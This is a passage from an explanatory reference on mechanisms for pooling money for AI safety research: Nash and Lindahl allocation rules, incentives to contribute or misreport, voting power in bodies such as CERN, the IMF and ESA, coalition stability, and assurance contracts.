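At the maximum, all the programmes that receive money must have the same total, since otherwise moving money from one with a lower total to one with a higher total would increase the Nash product. If we multiply each programme's total by the money it receives and add up the results, each member's part of the sum equals its contribution, so the sum equals the size of the pool. The sum also equals the common total multiplied by the size of the pool, so the common total is always one.

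We can therefore read these numbers as each party's share of the cost. For every dollar spent on evaluations, A pays 70 cents and B pays 30. For every dollar spent on oversight, B pays 30 cents and C pays 70.

| Party | Pays for evaluations | Pays for oversight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| B | 25.7 | 4.3 | 30 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 85.7 | 14.3 | 100 |

Under this rule, every member, including B, splits its money in proportion to the payoff it gets from each programme. Once the pool announces the totals, each member can work out its own payments without knowing what the others want.

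The shares are a version of Lindahl's cost shares, applied to several programmes and a fixed total. Kroer and Peters (2025), in *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps*, define a Lindahl equilibrium by giving each member its own price for each programme. At those prices, every member can afford the chosen distribution and prefers no other it can afford. A's 60 million buys 85.7 million of evaluations at 70 cents per dollar, B's 30 million buys 100 million of research at 30 cents, and C's 10 million buys 14.3 million of oversight at 70 cents. According to *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (2026), Lindahl equilibrium and the Nash product rule give the same result when payoffs are linear, meaning that each further dollar for a programme is worth as much as the last.

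Therefore, no group of members could withdraw its own money and spend it in a way that all of them preferred. For example, if B and C left and spent their combined 40 million on oversight, C's payoff would rise to 40. But B would be worse off, because their 40 million could give it a payoff of at most 40, and it already has 100.

The Nash rule and Lindahl equilibrium differ when a programme can absorb only a limited amount of money, for instance because a research team can't hire any faster. Kroer and Peters point out that the Nash rule then loses its fairness properties, while Lindahl equilibrium keeps them. They also give the first efficient method of computing a Lindahl equilibrium with funding caps, so a pool that funds small teams would do better to use Lindahl equilibrium.

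### Finding the distribution in rounds

Members can also find the Nash distribution without solving a maximisation problem. They start with any distribution that gives every programme something. Each member then divides its contribution among its approved programmes in proportion to the payoff it currently gets from each. They add up the results and repeat. Starting from an even split, the example develops as follows, in millions:

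| Round | Interpretability | Evaluations | Oversight | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 30 | 45 | 20 | 5 |
| 2 | 24 | 56.8 | 17.2 | 2 |
| 3 | 17.8 | 65.2 | 15.9 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 84.0 | 14.4 | 0.1 |
| Limit | 0 | 85.7 | 14.3 | 0 |

In the first round, A divides its money equally between interpretability and evaluations. B also supports evaluations, so they receive more money than interpretability, and A increases their share of its own money in each later round.

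Thomas Cover studied the same procedure in 1984 as a way to choose a portfolio of stocks, and showed that the product approaches its maximum. Kroer and Peters proved that the remaining error shrinks at least as fast as one divided by the number of rounds. From the first round on, each member pays only for programmes it approves of, so the group can stop early without making anyone fund research it rejects.

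### The incentive to contribute

The main theorem in *Funding Public Projects* is that if a member contributes an extra dollar, the programmes it approves of receive at least one more dollar in total. Paying more therefore never increases the amount that goes to programmes the member rejects.

If A and B pool their 90 million without C, they put it all into evaluations. When C adds 10 million, oversight gets 14.3 million and evaluations drop to 85.7 million. All of C's money goes to oversight, and B moves 4.3 million of its own there because C's contribution lowers B's price for oversight.

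The proof tracks U, the fraction of the pool that goes to one member's approved programmes, as that member gradually raises its contribution from zero to the full amount. Brandl and his co-authors compare the rule's response with an alternative that scales up all the member's approved programmes by the same small percentage and scales down the rest. The rule's response must do at least as well as this alternative, so U must rise at a rate of at least (1 − U) divided by the size of the pool, per extra dollar. This is the rate at which U would rise if the whole extra dollar went to approved programmes and no other money moved. Adding up the increases gives the theorem.

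The conditional utilitarian rule gives the same incentive, but it isn't always efficient. The Nash rule is the only one the researchers know of that combines efficiency with this incentive for any number of projects. They think it may be the only such rule, but they couldn't prove it.

The theorem gives a party a reason to contribute only if a dollar it keeps is worth no more to it than a dollar spent on an approved programme. This is plausible for a foundation that has already set aside a research budget, but less so for a company that could spend the money on its own products.

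Contributing 10 million raises C's payoff by 14.3 million, so C should join unless it values a dollar in hand at more than 1.43 dollars of research. The same threshold applies to A, whose 60 million raises its payoff by 85.7 million. B may have less reason to contribute. If A and C would fund evaluations and oversight anyway, B gets a payoff of 70 million without contributing, and its own 30 million adds only 30 million. B would then keep its money if it valued a dollar in hand even slightly more than a dollar of research.

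The incentive can also fail when members like some approved programmes much more than others. Suppose three foundations have 10 million dollars each. Each values a dollar for its own pet project at 1.8, a dollar for a shared project at 1, and a dollar for the other two pet projects at nothing. Acting alone, each funds its own pet project and gets 18 million in value. If all three pool their money, the Nash rule puts all 30 million into the shared project, and each gets 30 million. But if only two pool, the rule puts their 20 million into the shared project, and the third gets 20 million from that plus 18 million from its own pet project. Its total is 38 million, so it does better by staying out. If all three reason this way, each ends up with 18 million.

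*Funding Public Projects* proves that, with at least three members and four projects, no efficient rule can always make contributing as good as spending the same money on one's favourite project. The Nash rule does guarantee each member at least the payoff its own money could buy if nobody else spent anything.

### Joining a pool and founding one

The theorem about contributions holds the other members' contributions fixed, so it compares staying in the pool with leaving while the others keep pooling. A party deciding whether to help found a pool faces a different comparison, because the alternative may be that no pool forms. In the last two columns of the table, each party spends its own money on a programme it approves of.

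| Party | Payoff in the pool | Payoff if it leaves and the others pool | Payoff if no pool forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85.7 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 100 | 30 to 100 | 30 |
| C | 14.3 | 10 | 40 |

B's middle payoff is a range because A and C have no approved programme in common. The rule doesn't determine whether A's money would go to interpretability or evaluations, or whether C's would go to verification or oversight.

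C would join an existing pool but refuse to found one. As under the conditional utilitarian rule, C loses when B moves money from oversight to evaluations, but under the Nash product rule C can recover a little of that money by joining. The theorem holds for C, but it does not rule out the loss that the pool itself causes.

Whether C should join depends on whether it can stop A and B from pooling their money without it. They don't need C's consent to pool their own 90 million, and if C expects them to do so, it should compare a payoff of 14.3 from joining with 10 from staying out. If A and B announce that they will go ahead only with all three, C can keep its payoff of 40 by refusing. A and B would do better to start without C and let it join later.

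The Nash product rule multiplies the parties' whole payoffs, so the default doesn't affect the result. John Nash's 1950 solution to the bargaining problem did account for the default, because it multiplied the bargainers' *gains* over what they would get without a deal. Using gains here wouldn't help A and C, because the only efficient distribution that leaves neither below its default is still 60 million for evaluations and 40 million for oversight.

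### When programmes need each other

The Nash rule works better under *Leontief preferences*, the case described earlier in which the programme furthest behind limits a member's payoff. For these preferences, *Coordinating Charitable Donations* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2023) proved that exactly one distribution is stable when each member spends its own money in its own interest, and the Nash product rule selects that distribution. *Fisher Meets Lindahl* (2025) shows that the Nash rule also matches Lindahl equilibrium in this case. The match holds for any payoff that doubles when all spending doubles, as long as extra money never becomes more valuable as spending grows.

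The parties can reach this distribution by taking turns. On its turn, each party sees what the others have spent and redistributes its own money as it likes best. The table shows the steps for A, B and C if they have Leontief preferences and move in the order C, B, A.

| After round | Interpretability | Evaluations | Oversight | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 17.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 25.6 | 10 |
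| 3 | 30.5 | 30.5 | 28.9 | 10 |
| 4 | 30.1 | 30.1 | 29.7 | 10 |
| Limit | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 |

C first divides its 10 million between verification and oversight, then moves everything to verification when it sees that B is funding oversight. B gradually leaves evaluations to A for the same reason. The parties must publish what they spend, but they don't have to reveal their preferences or obey a central authority. C's payoff is 10 with or without a pool, so it no longer has a reason to oppose one.

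The Nash rule is strategyproof here, even against groups, because each member's money goes only to the approved programmes that limit its payoff. Suppose a group could gain by lying. The programmes that limited its members' payoffs would then have to receive more money in total. The group isn't paying more, so some outsider must be paying more towards them. But that outsider pays only for programmes that limit its own payoff, so it can't be worse off, and we can add it to the group. Repeating this step brings everyone into the group. The new distribution would then improve on one that was already efficient, which is impossible.

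Brandt and colleagues also show that a member always gets a higher payoff by contributing more, but the increase may be smaller than the contribution. If A adds 10 million, it has to divide the money between two programmes, and its payoff rises by only 5 million. A would therefore still be tempted to keep money it could use elsewhere.

These results depend on members being unable to make up for a shortage in one programme with more of another. Suppose instead that two members each have 6 million to divide among programmes P, Q and R. The first member's payoff is spending on P times spending on Q, and the second's is spending on Q times spending on R. If each member acts in its own interest, all three programmes get 4 million and both payoffs are 16. Giving Q 6 million and the other two 3 million each would raise both payoffs to 18. If the pool used the stable distribution as its rule, the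 first member could also get 18 by pretending to care only about P, because its 6 million would then go to P while the second member's was split equally between Q and R. Real research programmes are probably partial complements like these, so a pool shouldn't count on members to be honest or to reach an efficient result by themselves.

### What members can gain by lying

With linear payoffs, members can sometimes gain by hiding their approval of a popular programme. The rule then undercounts their payoff and sends more money to the other programmes they approve of. Suppose four members contribute 10 million each. The first approves of P and Q, the second of P and R, the third of Q and R, and the fourth of only R. If everyone is honest, P and Q get about 7.2 million each, R gets 25.6 million, and the second member's payoff is 32.8 million. If the second member claims to approve only of P,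 the rule gives 20 million each to P and R. The second member actually approves of both, so its payoff rises to the full 40 million.

The earlier impossibility theorem means that a larger pool can't remove this problem without giving up efficiency or the guarantee that every member gets something. Shutting members out of programmes they claimed to dislike would work in this example, since the second member would be left with only the 20 million for P. But Aziz and colleagues found in *Fair mixing* that members can sometimes gain by lying under the Nash rule even with this kind of exclusion.

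However, Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026), in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, proved that under the Nash product rule a member can at most double its payoff by lying if all members have equal weight. The largest possible gain grows with the number of programmes under the egalitarian rule, and with the number of members under the sequential utilitarian rule. They also proved that no rule can have a limit below two if it guarantees *average fair share*, which requires that when a group of members all approve of some programme, their average payoff, as a fraction of the pool, is at least the group's share.

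In their simulations, some member could gain by lying under the Nash rule in almost every case, but never by much. A member would also need to know roughly what the others were going to report, and a wrong guess could cost it money, so secret ballots would help deter lying. The proof doesn't cover members with unequal contributions, such as A, B and C.

None of those three can gain by lying if it values its two approved programmes equally, but B ranks oversight above evaluations. If B hides its approval of evaluations, its whole 30 million goes to oversight, which then gets 40 million. B gains if A's 60 million stays in evaluations. If A's money goes to interpretability, evaluations get nothing, and the lie helps B only if it values a dollar for evaluations at less than 30 per cent of a dollar for oversight.

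Letting members report such differences in full would give them more ways to exaggerate. *Funding Public Projects* cites Aanund Hylland's theorem that, with graded preferences, the only efficient rules nobody can manipulate are dictatorships.

In a pool of three or four members, the conditional utilitarian rule is efficient and strategyproof when members value their approved programmes equally. The Nash rule's advantage in such a pool is that small members do better. C gets 14.3 instead of 10, which gives it a reason to join, and A gets 85.7 instead of 90, still well above the 60 it could get alone.

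## Votes when contributions are unequal

The Nash product rule calculates a distribution from what members approve of, so nobody has to vote on it. Most international funds and research organisations vote instead, and a member that pays six times as much as another may expect six times as many votes. But extra votes don't always bring extra influence, because a member's votes matter only when they change the result.

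### Voting weight and voting power

Suppose each party gets one vote for every million dollars it contributes, so A has 60 votes, B has 30 and C has 10. If a proposal needs more than half the votes, A is a dictator, because it can pass any proposal alone and block any proposal from the others. A could spend the whole pool on interpretability, which would give B and C a payoff of zero, and they would do better to keep their money.

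In 1965, John Banzhaf proposed a way to measure this kind of power. A member is *decisive* in a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. The member's *Banzhaf index* is the number of winning coalitions in which it is decisive, divided by the sum of these numbers for all members. The table shows the decisive members at three thresholds. B and C together have only 40 votes, so they cannot win at any of them.

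| Coalition | Votes | More than half | Two thirds | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 60 | A | Loses | Loses |
| A and B | 90 | A | A and B | A and B |
| A and C | 70 | A | A and C | Loses |
| All three | 100 | A | A | A and B |
| **Banzhaf index (A, B, C)** | | 1, 0, 0 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

With a two-thirds threshold, A is decisive in three coalitions and B and C in one each. B pays three times as much as C but has the same power, because A can win with either of them. With a three-quarters threshold, C's 10 votes are too few for A to win without B, so C has no power.

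Small changes in money can therefore cause large changes in power. At the two-thirds threshold, B could cut its contribution from 30 to 21 million and still have an index of 1/5. If B cut it to 20 million, A would be a dictator. If B instead paid 36 million, A and C together would fall just short of two thirds, so B's index would rise to 1/2 and C's would fall to zero.

The index counts every coalition equally and ignores what the members want. With a two-thirds threshold, C's fifth of the power comes from its coalition with A, but no deal between them would leave both better off than the default. A is more likely to bargain with B. A and B could put everything into evaluations, or B could hold out for as much as 40 million for oversight, which would leave A with its default payoff of 60. C's payoff would then be 40, although its vote played no part.

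### Equal votes and unequal bills at CERN

Most international organisations don't weight votes by money. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal literature review, about 45 per cent of those in the decades after the Second World War used majority voting, 35 per cent unanimity and 20 per cent weighted votes.

CERN's member states each have one vote, although their contributions are very unequal. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), as amended in 1971, bases each state's contribution on its average national income over three years. The Council of member states sets the scale of contributions every three years by a two-thirds majority of all members, and it adopts the budget by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting.

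In our example, B and C could outvote A under this rule, as they could under a simple majority. CERN's large payers have some protection against being outvoted. A state pays only for the programmes it takes part in. The Council can cap any state's percentage of a programme's cost, and it can limit spending during the programme's initial period. Once either limit is set, any participating state can block a change to it. A large payer can therefore sometimes veto an increase in what it pays, but it has no special say over how CERN spends the money.

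Small payers get an equal vote and access to laboratories that they could hardly build alone. But a state loses its vote if it owes more than its combined contributions for the current year and the previous one. A state that joins late also pays towards what existing members have already built, which reduces those members' contributions.

The drawback of this arrangement is that the largest contributors depend on the judgement of states with less money at stake. This is probably easier to accept at CERN because its convention limits it to particle physics and closely related research. Members of a safety pool would choose among rival research programmes, some of them useful to their own products, so a large contributor would have more to fear from losing a vote.

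### Votes by subscription at the World Bank and the IMF

The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) give more votes to countries that subscribe more capital. The World Bank's *Subscriptions and Voting Power of Member Countries* gives figures for its main lending arm as of April 2026. The figures fit a formula in which each of the 189 members gets 857 *basic votes*, plus one vote for every 100,000 dollars it has subscribed, measured in 1944 dollars.

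| Member | Share of subscriptions | Votes | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.89% | 466,319 | 15.98% |
| Japan | 7.25% | 200,742 | 6.88% |
| China | 6.05% | 167,716 | 5.75% |
| Germany | 4.30% | 119,435 | 4.09% |
| Palau | less than 0.005% | 873 | 0.03% |

Basic votes make up about 5.6 per cent of the total. They make votes cheap for the smallest members. Palau has subscribed about 1,800 dollars per vote, compared with about 100,000 for the United States. But Palau still has too few votes to affect many decisions.

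A high voting threshold gives the largest member more power than its share of votes suggests. Forethought reports that amendments to the Bank's charter need 85 per cent of the votes. The United States can block them alone, while Japan, China and Germany would all have to vote no to do the same. The United States would keep its veto if its voting share fell by nearly one percentage point, but would lose it if the share fell below 15 per cent.

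Bretton Woods Project's *IMF and World Bank decision making and governance* (2020) put the American share of IMF votes at 16.52 per cent, enough to veto major decisions. The largest members each have their own seat on the executive board, while smaller countries share seats, with two directors representing 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa. The board usually decides by consensus, but voting weights still matter because everyone knows who would win or block a vote if the discussion failed.

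Weighted votes attract rich members, but the weights can become outdated. *The Governance* (2024) argues that the IMF's voting shares have not kept up with changes in the world economy, which undermines its ability to act as a cooperative institution. Revising the shares is difficult because one country can gain voting share only if others lose it, as GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division* points out. Existing shareholders may also be able to block the change. A passage quoted by Forethought says that the World Bank's major shareholders, especially the United States, have influence out of proportion to what they currently pay. A research pool could keep its weights current by writing an automatic rule into its charter, such as basing votes on the last three years of payments.

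### Contracts in return for contributions at ESA

The European Space Agency (ESA) gives members that contribute more money contracts instead of extra votes. ESA's *Convention for the establishment of a European Space Agency* (2005) requires all members to pay for mandatory activities, including a science programme, roughly in proportion to national income. No state has to pay more than a quarter of the total, and all must agree on the funding for each five-year period. Programmes to develop satellites and launchers can be optional. A state that opts out of one doesn't pay for it or vote on it, and each state that takes part normally has one vote.

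Optional programmes let parties contribute according to their preferences. In our example, A could subscribe to evaluations, and B and C to oversight. This would produce the 60 and 40 million split that improves on the default, if A and C were willing to fund their second choices.

ESA also tries to give each country's industry a fair share of the work. A state's *return coefficient* is its percentage of the value of all contracts divided by its percentage of all contributions. If a state pays 10 per cent of the contributions and its companies win 8 per cent of the contracts, its coefficient is 0.8. ESA weights contracts by their technological interest, so that a state isn't fully compensated with routine work. The ideal coefficient is 1, and the Council may not set the minimum below 0.8. If a country seems likely to fall below the minimum, the Director General must propose a remedy that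 takes precedence over the normal contracting rules. European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as "Fundamental"* reports that, in practice, members get between 0.9 and 0.95 over five years.

Unlike a decomposable distribution, ESA's guarantee concerns who does the work rather than what the work is about. It also covers contracts but not scientific results. *ESA Science Programme Missions* (2024) compares each country's share of first authors on mission papers with its share of contributions to the science programme. The two shares are within about 20 per cent of each other for most founding members, but their ratio varies widely among smaller members. A country may therefore get its money back in contracts while its scientists get much less from the missions.

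People who know the system well generally think guaranteed returns encourage governments to contribute. Zervos (2018), in *European Policies and the Space Industry Value Chain*, explains that they help national politicians justify spending on a joint programme. European Spaceflight calls the policy a significant incentive to contribute generously, and reports that in December 2024 member states strongly supported keeping it. The UK Space Agency's *ESA Evaluation Synthesis Report* found that the value of Britain's contracts nearly matched its payments, and estimated that each pound of public investment brought £7.49 in benefits to the British economy. None of this shows how much governments would pay without the guarantee. Zervos notes that ESA publishes only data that all its members have agreed to release, which makes the policy hard to test.

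The policy's costs are also easier to describe than to measure. Companies bidding for ESA work may have to choose subcontractors partly by country. In its position paper *Towards an evolution of the ESA Geographical Return*, the space industry group Eurospace complains of fragmentation and of the large control system ESA needs to run the process. In a report for the European Union, Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, blamed the policy for inefficiency and for holding back innovation. Critics have also pointed to delays to the Ariane 6 rocket, but the delays alone don't show how much the policy contributed to them.

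ESA has since proposed a way to keep fair returns without fixing the winners' nationalities in advance. For its European Launcher Challenge, it planned to let companies form whatever teams they liked and then align each country's contribution with what its companies had won. ESA calls this "Fair Contribution", according to European Spaceflight. The approach improves the choice of contractor but makes the budget less certain, because a government might refuse to pay more when its companies do well.

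### Common pots in European research

European countries that issue joint calls for research proposals face the same problem on a smaller scale. In a *real common pot*, they combine their money and fund the best proposals wherever the researchers work. In a *virtual common pot*, reviewers rank all the proposals together, but each country pays only for its own researchers. In a *mixed common pot*, each country keeps most of its money for its own researchers and puts the rest into a shared fund, which can pay for good proposals from countries that have run out of money.

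Suppose A, B and C use their 100 million to fund 50 projects by their own researchers, at 2 million each. Reviewers judge that 20 of the best 50 proposals came from A's researchers, 18 from B's and 12 from C's.

| Common pot | Projects for A | Projects for B and C | Funded from the best fifty | A's return coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual | 30 | 20 | 40 | 1 |
| Mixed, one fifth shared | 24 | 26 | 46 | 0.8 |
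| Real | 20 | 30 | 50 | 0.67 |

With a virtual pot, A funds ten proposals that aren't among the best fifty, while B and C reject ten better ones. A small shared fund prevents more than half of this waste. Large payers are safest under a virtual pot, and small payers with strong researchers gain most from a real pot.

Governments still have reasons to avoid real pots. VoxEU's *Joint programming in European science and technology policy* mentions disputes over *juste retour* (fair return), which arise when a country's researchers win less than it paid in. Countries might also cut their own funding and rely on their partners, and some would have to change their laws before paying into a common budget.

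The best evidence on how guaranteed returns reduce a fund's impact comes from Eurostars, a European programme that supports research by small companies. It used a virtual pot, so whether a company got a grant depended partly on how much money its country had left. Researchers could therefore compare similar companies with and without grants. *Estimating the causal effect of R&D subsidies in a pan-European program* (Czarnitzki and Hünermund, 2019) found that grants had no effect on jobs or sales on average, but did help companies with high-quality projects. It estimated that a real pot would have created 53 per cent more jobs and led to 48 per cent higher sales.

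An earlier version of the study, *Estimating the Local Average Treatment Effect of R&D Subsidies* (Hünermund and Czarnitzki, 2016), estimated that a real pot would have reduced the cost per job created by 27 per cent, or created about 37 per cent more jobs for the same money. The size of the gain is therefore uncertain. Jobs and sales are also poor measures of safety research, which may be valuable without helping anyone's business.

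A real pot would lose some of its advantage if countries contributed less to it. If jobs rise in proportion to spending, a pot that creates 53 per cent more jobs per euro could receive about 35 per cent less money and still create as many jobs as the virtual pot. By the 2016 estimate, the drop could be at most 27 per cent. Guaranteed returns would therefore be worthwhile only if they prevented a fairly large drop in contributions. In a safety pool, guaranteeing full returns would also remove much of the reason to pool, since each company would mostly be paying its own researchers. A mixed pot seems a better compromise, because it limits how much each member can lose while still awarding some of the money on quality.

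### Payers, those affected and double majorities

A practical reason to give larger contributors more votes is that they may otherwise refuse to join. Forethought's review reports that the International Seabed Authority, which governs deep-sea mining, failed to get the United States to join without weighted voting. The review tentatively concludes that weighted votes would be feasible among Western allies, perhaps especially where members contribute substantial sums, as they probably would in a joint AI project. Larger contributors also have a reason to avoid waste. With equal votes, members that pay little can approve a project that costs more than it is worth, because others cover most of the cost.

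People affected by a decision also have a claim to a say in it, even if they contribute little or nothing. Countries that borrow from the IMF must live with its loan conditions, even though they have few votes. Likewise, much of the harm from AI may fall on people who pay nothing into a safety pool. But AI safety affects nearly everyone, so this principle doesn't identify who should sit on the board. One option is to give groups equal weight. The World Bank's investment-insurance agency uses extra votes to give developed and developing countries equal totals, according to Forethought. A research pool could divide votes equally between companies and public-interest members, but someone would have to choose the public-interest members.

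A *double majority* requires a proposal to win the votes of more than half the members, and those members must contribute more than half the money. Suppose three projects each cost 100 million, of which parties A, B and C would pay 60, 30 and 10 million. Each party votes for a project if the project is worth more to it than its share of the cost.

| Worth to A, B and C | Total worth | One vote each | Votes by money | Double majority |
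|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32, 32, 32 | 96 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 70, 5, 5 | 80 | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| 55, 60, 60 | 175 | Passes | Fails | Fails |

The double majority stops B and C from wasting A's money on the first project, and stops A from wasting B and C's money on the second. But it also blocks the third project, which is worth far more than it costs, because A would have to pay 60 million for something worth 55 million to it. If the parties changed their payments to 50, 35 and 15 million, all three would gain and the project would pass. A double majority works better if the parties can renegotiate how much each pays.

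Organisations tend to reserve double majorities for their largest decisions. ESA can start a new phase of an optional programme only if two thirds of the participating states agree and those states provide at least two thirds of the contributions. Amending the IMF's charter requires the approval of three fifths of the members with 85 per cent of the votes, according to an IMF brief. CERN's convention could take effect only once at least seven states, including Switzerland, had ratified it and their contributions made up at least 75 per cent of the total.

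For A, B and C, ESA's rule gives the same result as a two-thirds vote by money. A can win with either partner, and the Banzhaf indices are again 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. If A paid 70 million, B 20 million and C 10 million, A would be a dictator in a vote by money but would still need a partner under ESA's double majority.

In a larger pool, a double majority can shift much of the power to small members. Suppose A pays 60 million and ten foundations pay 4 million each. If a proposal needs more than half of the members and more than half of the money, A must win over at least five foundations. A's Banzhaf index is about 34 per cent, and each foundation's is 6.6 per cent. A could still block any proposal, but it would have about a third of the power while paying 60 per cent of the cost. Here too, the charter would have to stop A from signing up subsidiaries as extra members.

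## Getting parties to join and pay

Each party has to decide whether to join a pool before the pool can vote on anything. Extra votes or guaranteed contracts can make membership worth more to a large contributor. But a party can still free-ride from outside the pool, and even the Nash product rule gives a company no reason to pay if it would rather spend the money on its own products.

### Why only some parties join

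Suppose five identical parties can each pay into a pool that funds research, and every dollar of research is worth 40 cents to each of them. A party that pays alone loses 60 cents on the dollar. If k parties join and pay a dollar each, each member gets 0.4k dollars of value, so members gain only if 0.4k is more than 1, which requires at least three members. The table shows each party's gain for every dollar that each member pays.

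| Members | Member's net gain | Outsider's gain | Member's gain if it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.0 | none outside | 1.6 |

When all five parties are members, one that leaves raises its gain from 1 to 1.6 dollars, because the other four keep paying. When four are members, leaving raises a member's gain from 0.6 to 1.2. When three are members, none has a reason to leave, because the remaining two would lose money by continuing and would stop. An outsider has no reason to join the three either, since its gain would fall from 1.2 to 0.6. Three members therefore form a *stable coalition*, one that no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. The five parties together then gain 3 dollars, instead of the 5 they would gain if all were members.

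This reasoning comes from the study of cartels. Firms in a cartel hold back output to keep the price high, while a firm outside can sell as much as it likes at that price. In 1983, Claude d'Aspremont and his co-authors worked out when such a cartel would hold together, and environmental economists later applied the idea to treaties. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) studied agreements that no third party can enforce. In both of his models, agreements achieved little when many countries shared the resource. Likewise, if 20 parties could use the research in the example above, a stable agreement would still have three members, the other 17 parties would pay nothing, and the group would get 15 per cent of the possible gain.

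The stable size also falls as the research becomes more valuable. If each dollar were worth 65 cents to every party, two members would be enough to make paying worthwhile, so a third could leave and the other two would still pay. This prediction has not held up well in the laboratory, where Burger and Kolstad (2009) found that larger benefits led to larger coalitions.

### An agreement that lapses unless everyone joins

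The five parties could include a *minimum participation clause*, under which their agreement takes effect only if all of them sign. A party that refuses then gets nothing instead of 1.6, and a party that signs gets 1, so all five should sign. CERN's convention had a milder clause, which required seven states and three quarters of the money.

If one of the five parties refuses to join, the other four can each still gain 0.6 by going ahead, so they have a good reason to replace the agreement with one that doesn't require all five. A party that expects this will refuse. A clause requiring only four members is slightly more credible, because the three left after a refusal would each gain just 0.2 by going ahead. A clause requiring three is fully credible, since the two left after a refusal would lose by going ahead, but it lets two of the five parties benefit without paying.

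Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, suggested that people who resent free riders might reject a profitable smaller group out of a sense of fairness, though they doubted that players who care only about their own payoff could commit themselves to doing so. They tested this at the University of Amsterdam. In each round, four players received 20 points each and said whether they were willing to join an organisation whose members had to contribute everything. The volunteers learned how many had volunteered and then voted on whether to go ahead, which required a unanimous vote. Members shared a running cost of 2 points. Non-members could choose how much to contribute. The same four people played 20 rounds together.

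In one version, each point contributed was worth 0.4 points to every player, so three members were enough to make a profit. In the other, each point was worth 0.65, so two were enough. Forty-four people took part in each version. The table shows how often the volunteers went ahead.

| Volunteers | Return of 0.4 | Return of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 28% |
| 2 | 3% | 38% |
| 3 | 23% | 37% |
| 4 | 69% | 91% |

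With a return of 0.4, three volunteers rejected a profitable organisation more than three-quarters of the time. Each would have gained about 3.3 points compared with having no organisation, but the free rider would have ended the round 20.7 points ahead of them. A player who minds each point of that gap even a sixth as much as losing a point will vote no. With a return of 0.65, the gap is the same but each member gains 18.3 points, so a member gives up much more by voting no. Three volunteers went ahead more often at the higher return, but still less than half the time.

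Threats to reject a partial agreement were therefore fairly credible, and they had some effect. With the lower return, 83 per cent of the organisations that formed included all four players, and with the higher return 68 per cent did. The drawback was that players formed an organisation in only 43 per cent of rounds with the lower return and about 60 per cent with the higher. Even so, average contributions with the lower return were 10.6 points, against 5.0 in a comparison game with no organisation to join. With the higher return they were 14.1 against 12.4, a difference that was not statistically significant.

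It is hard to know how far this carries over to companies and governments. Students who play 20 rounds with the same partners lose little by rejecting a three-member group in round five to get the fourth player to join in round six, but a research pool may get only one or two attempts. On the other hand, governments seem to care who else has signed. Kosfeld and colleagues mention that when the United States withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases in 2001, Australia's environment minister said he didn't think it would succeed without the Americans. A clause would also be more believable if the other parties lost something by going ahead without a missing one. For example, a foundation could offer the pool an extra grant only if all five join.

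### A good spending rule does not fix this

Starting in the 1970s, economists designed several mechanisms that lead self-interested parties to fund the right amount of a public good. Most of this work assumed that everyone would take part. In *A Voluntary Participation Game with a Non-Excludable Public Good*, Saijo and Yamato (1999) added an earlier stage in which each party decides whether to join. They showed that some parties may stay out even when the mechanism works perfectly for those who join, and that full participation becomes harder to sustain as the number of parties grows.

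Each of the three identical laboratories from the beginning of this reference gains 8√G million dollars from G million dollars of research. Suppose a flawless mechanism always funds the best amount for its members and splits the bill equally. If all three take part, they fund 144 million, pay 48 million each, and each comes out 48 million ahead. If one stays out, the other two fund 64 million, and the outsider gains 64 million without paying anything. So one of them stays out, and research falls to 64 million, even though the mechanism still funds the best amount for the two that remain.

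Kosfeld and colleagues similarly observe that setting up any institution to solve a free-rider problem is itself a public good, which everyone would like the others to provide. The same is true of setting up the spending rules in the earlier sections.

### Paying only if enough others pay

An *assurance contract* asks each party for a pledge and collects the money only if the pledges reach a target. Crowdfunding websites such as Kickstarter work this way. Suppose a method for detecting deception in AI models costs 30 million dollars to develop and is worth 10 million to each of five parties. An organiser asks each party for 6 million and promises to collect nothing unless all five pledge. If they all pledge, each gains 4 million. If any party refuses, the project doesn't go ahead and nobody pays, so no party can gain by refusing.

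A party might still not bother to pledge if it expects the fundraising to fail. The economist Alexander Tabarrok suggested in 1998 that the organiser pay a bonus to everyone who pledged if the target isn't met. With a bonus of $500,000 each, a party in this example does better by pledging, whatever it expects the others to do. The organiser pays no bonus if all five pledge, but if one refuses, the organiser owes the other four a total of $2 million.

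To choose a good target, the organiser has to know roughly what the research is worth to each party. If one of the five values the method at only 5 million, it won't pledge 6 million, and the project fails even though it is worth 45 million in total. The organiser could ask that party for less, but then the others have a reason to claim they don't value it much either. Asking four parties for 7.5 million each avoids depending on all five, but then every party would rather be the fifth, which gains 10 million instead of 2.5 million. The contract also relies on the parties not trying again after it fails. If four of them would fund the method anyway, the fifth can wait for them, just as it could with a participation clause.

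Assurance contracts suit a single large purchase, such as a shared computing cluster, better than a research programme. Research programmes often have no natural funding target, since an evaluations team, for example, can usually do something useful with half the money.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies the idea to competing AI companies. Under the clause, companies promise to give away part of any extremely large profits from AI. This makes winning the race less valuable, so companies are less tempted to cut corners on safety. Companies that haven't signed also benefit from a safer race, so each might wait for the others to sign. The paper therefore has the clause bind a company only if all its competitors have signed. Each company then compares everyone joining with nobody joining. In the paper's model, signing is attractive in many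 situations, and more so when the race is more dangerous.

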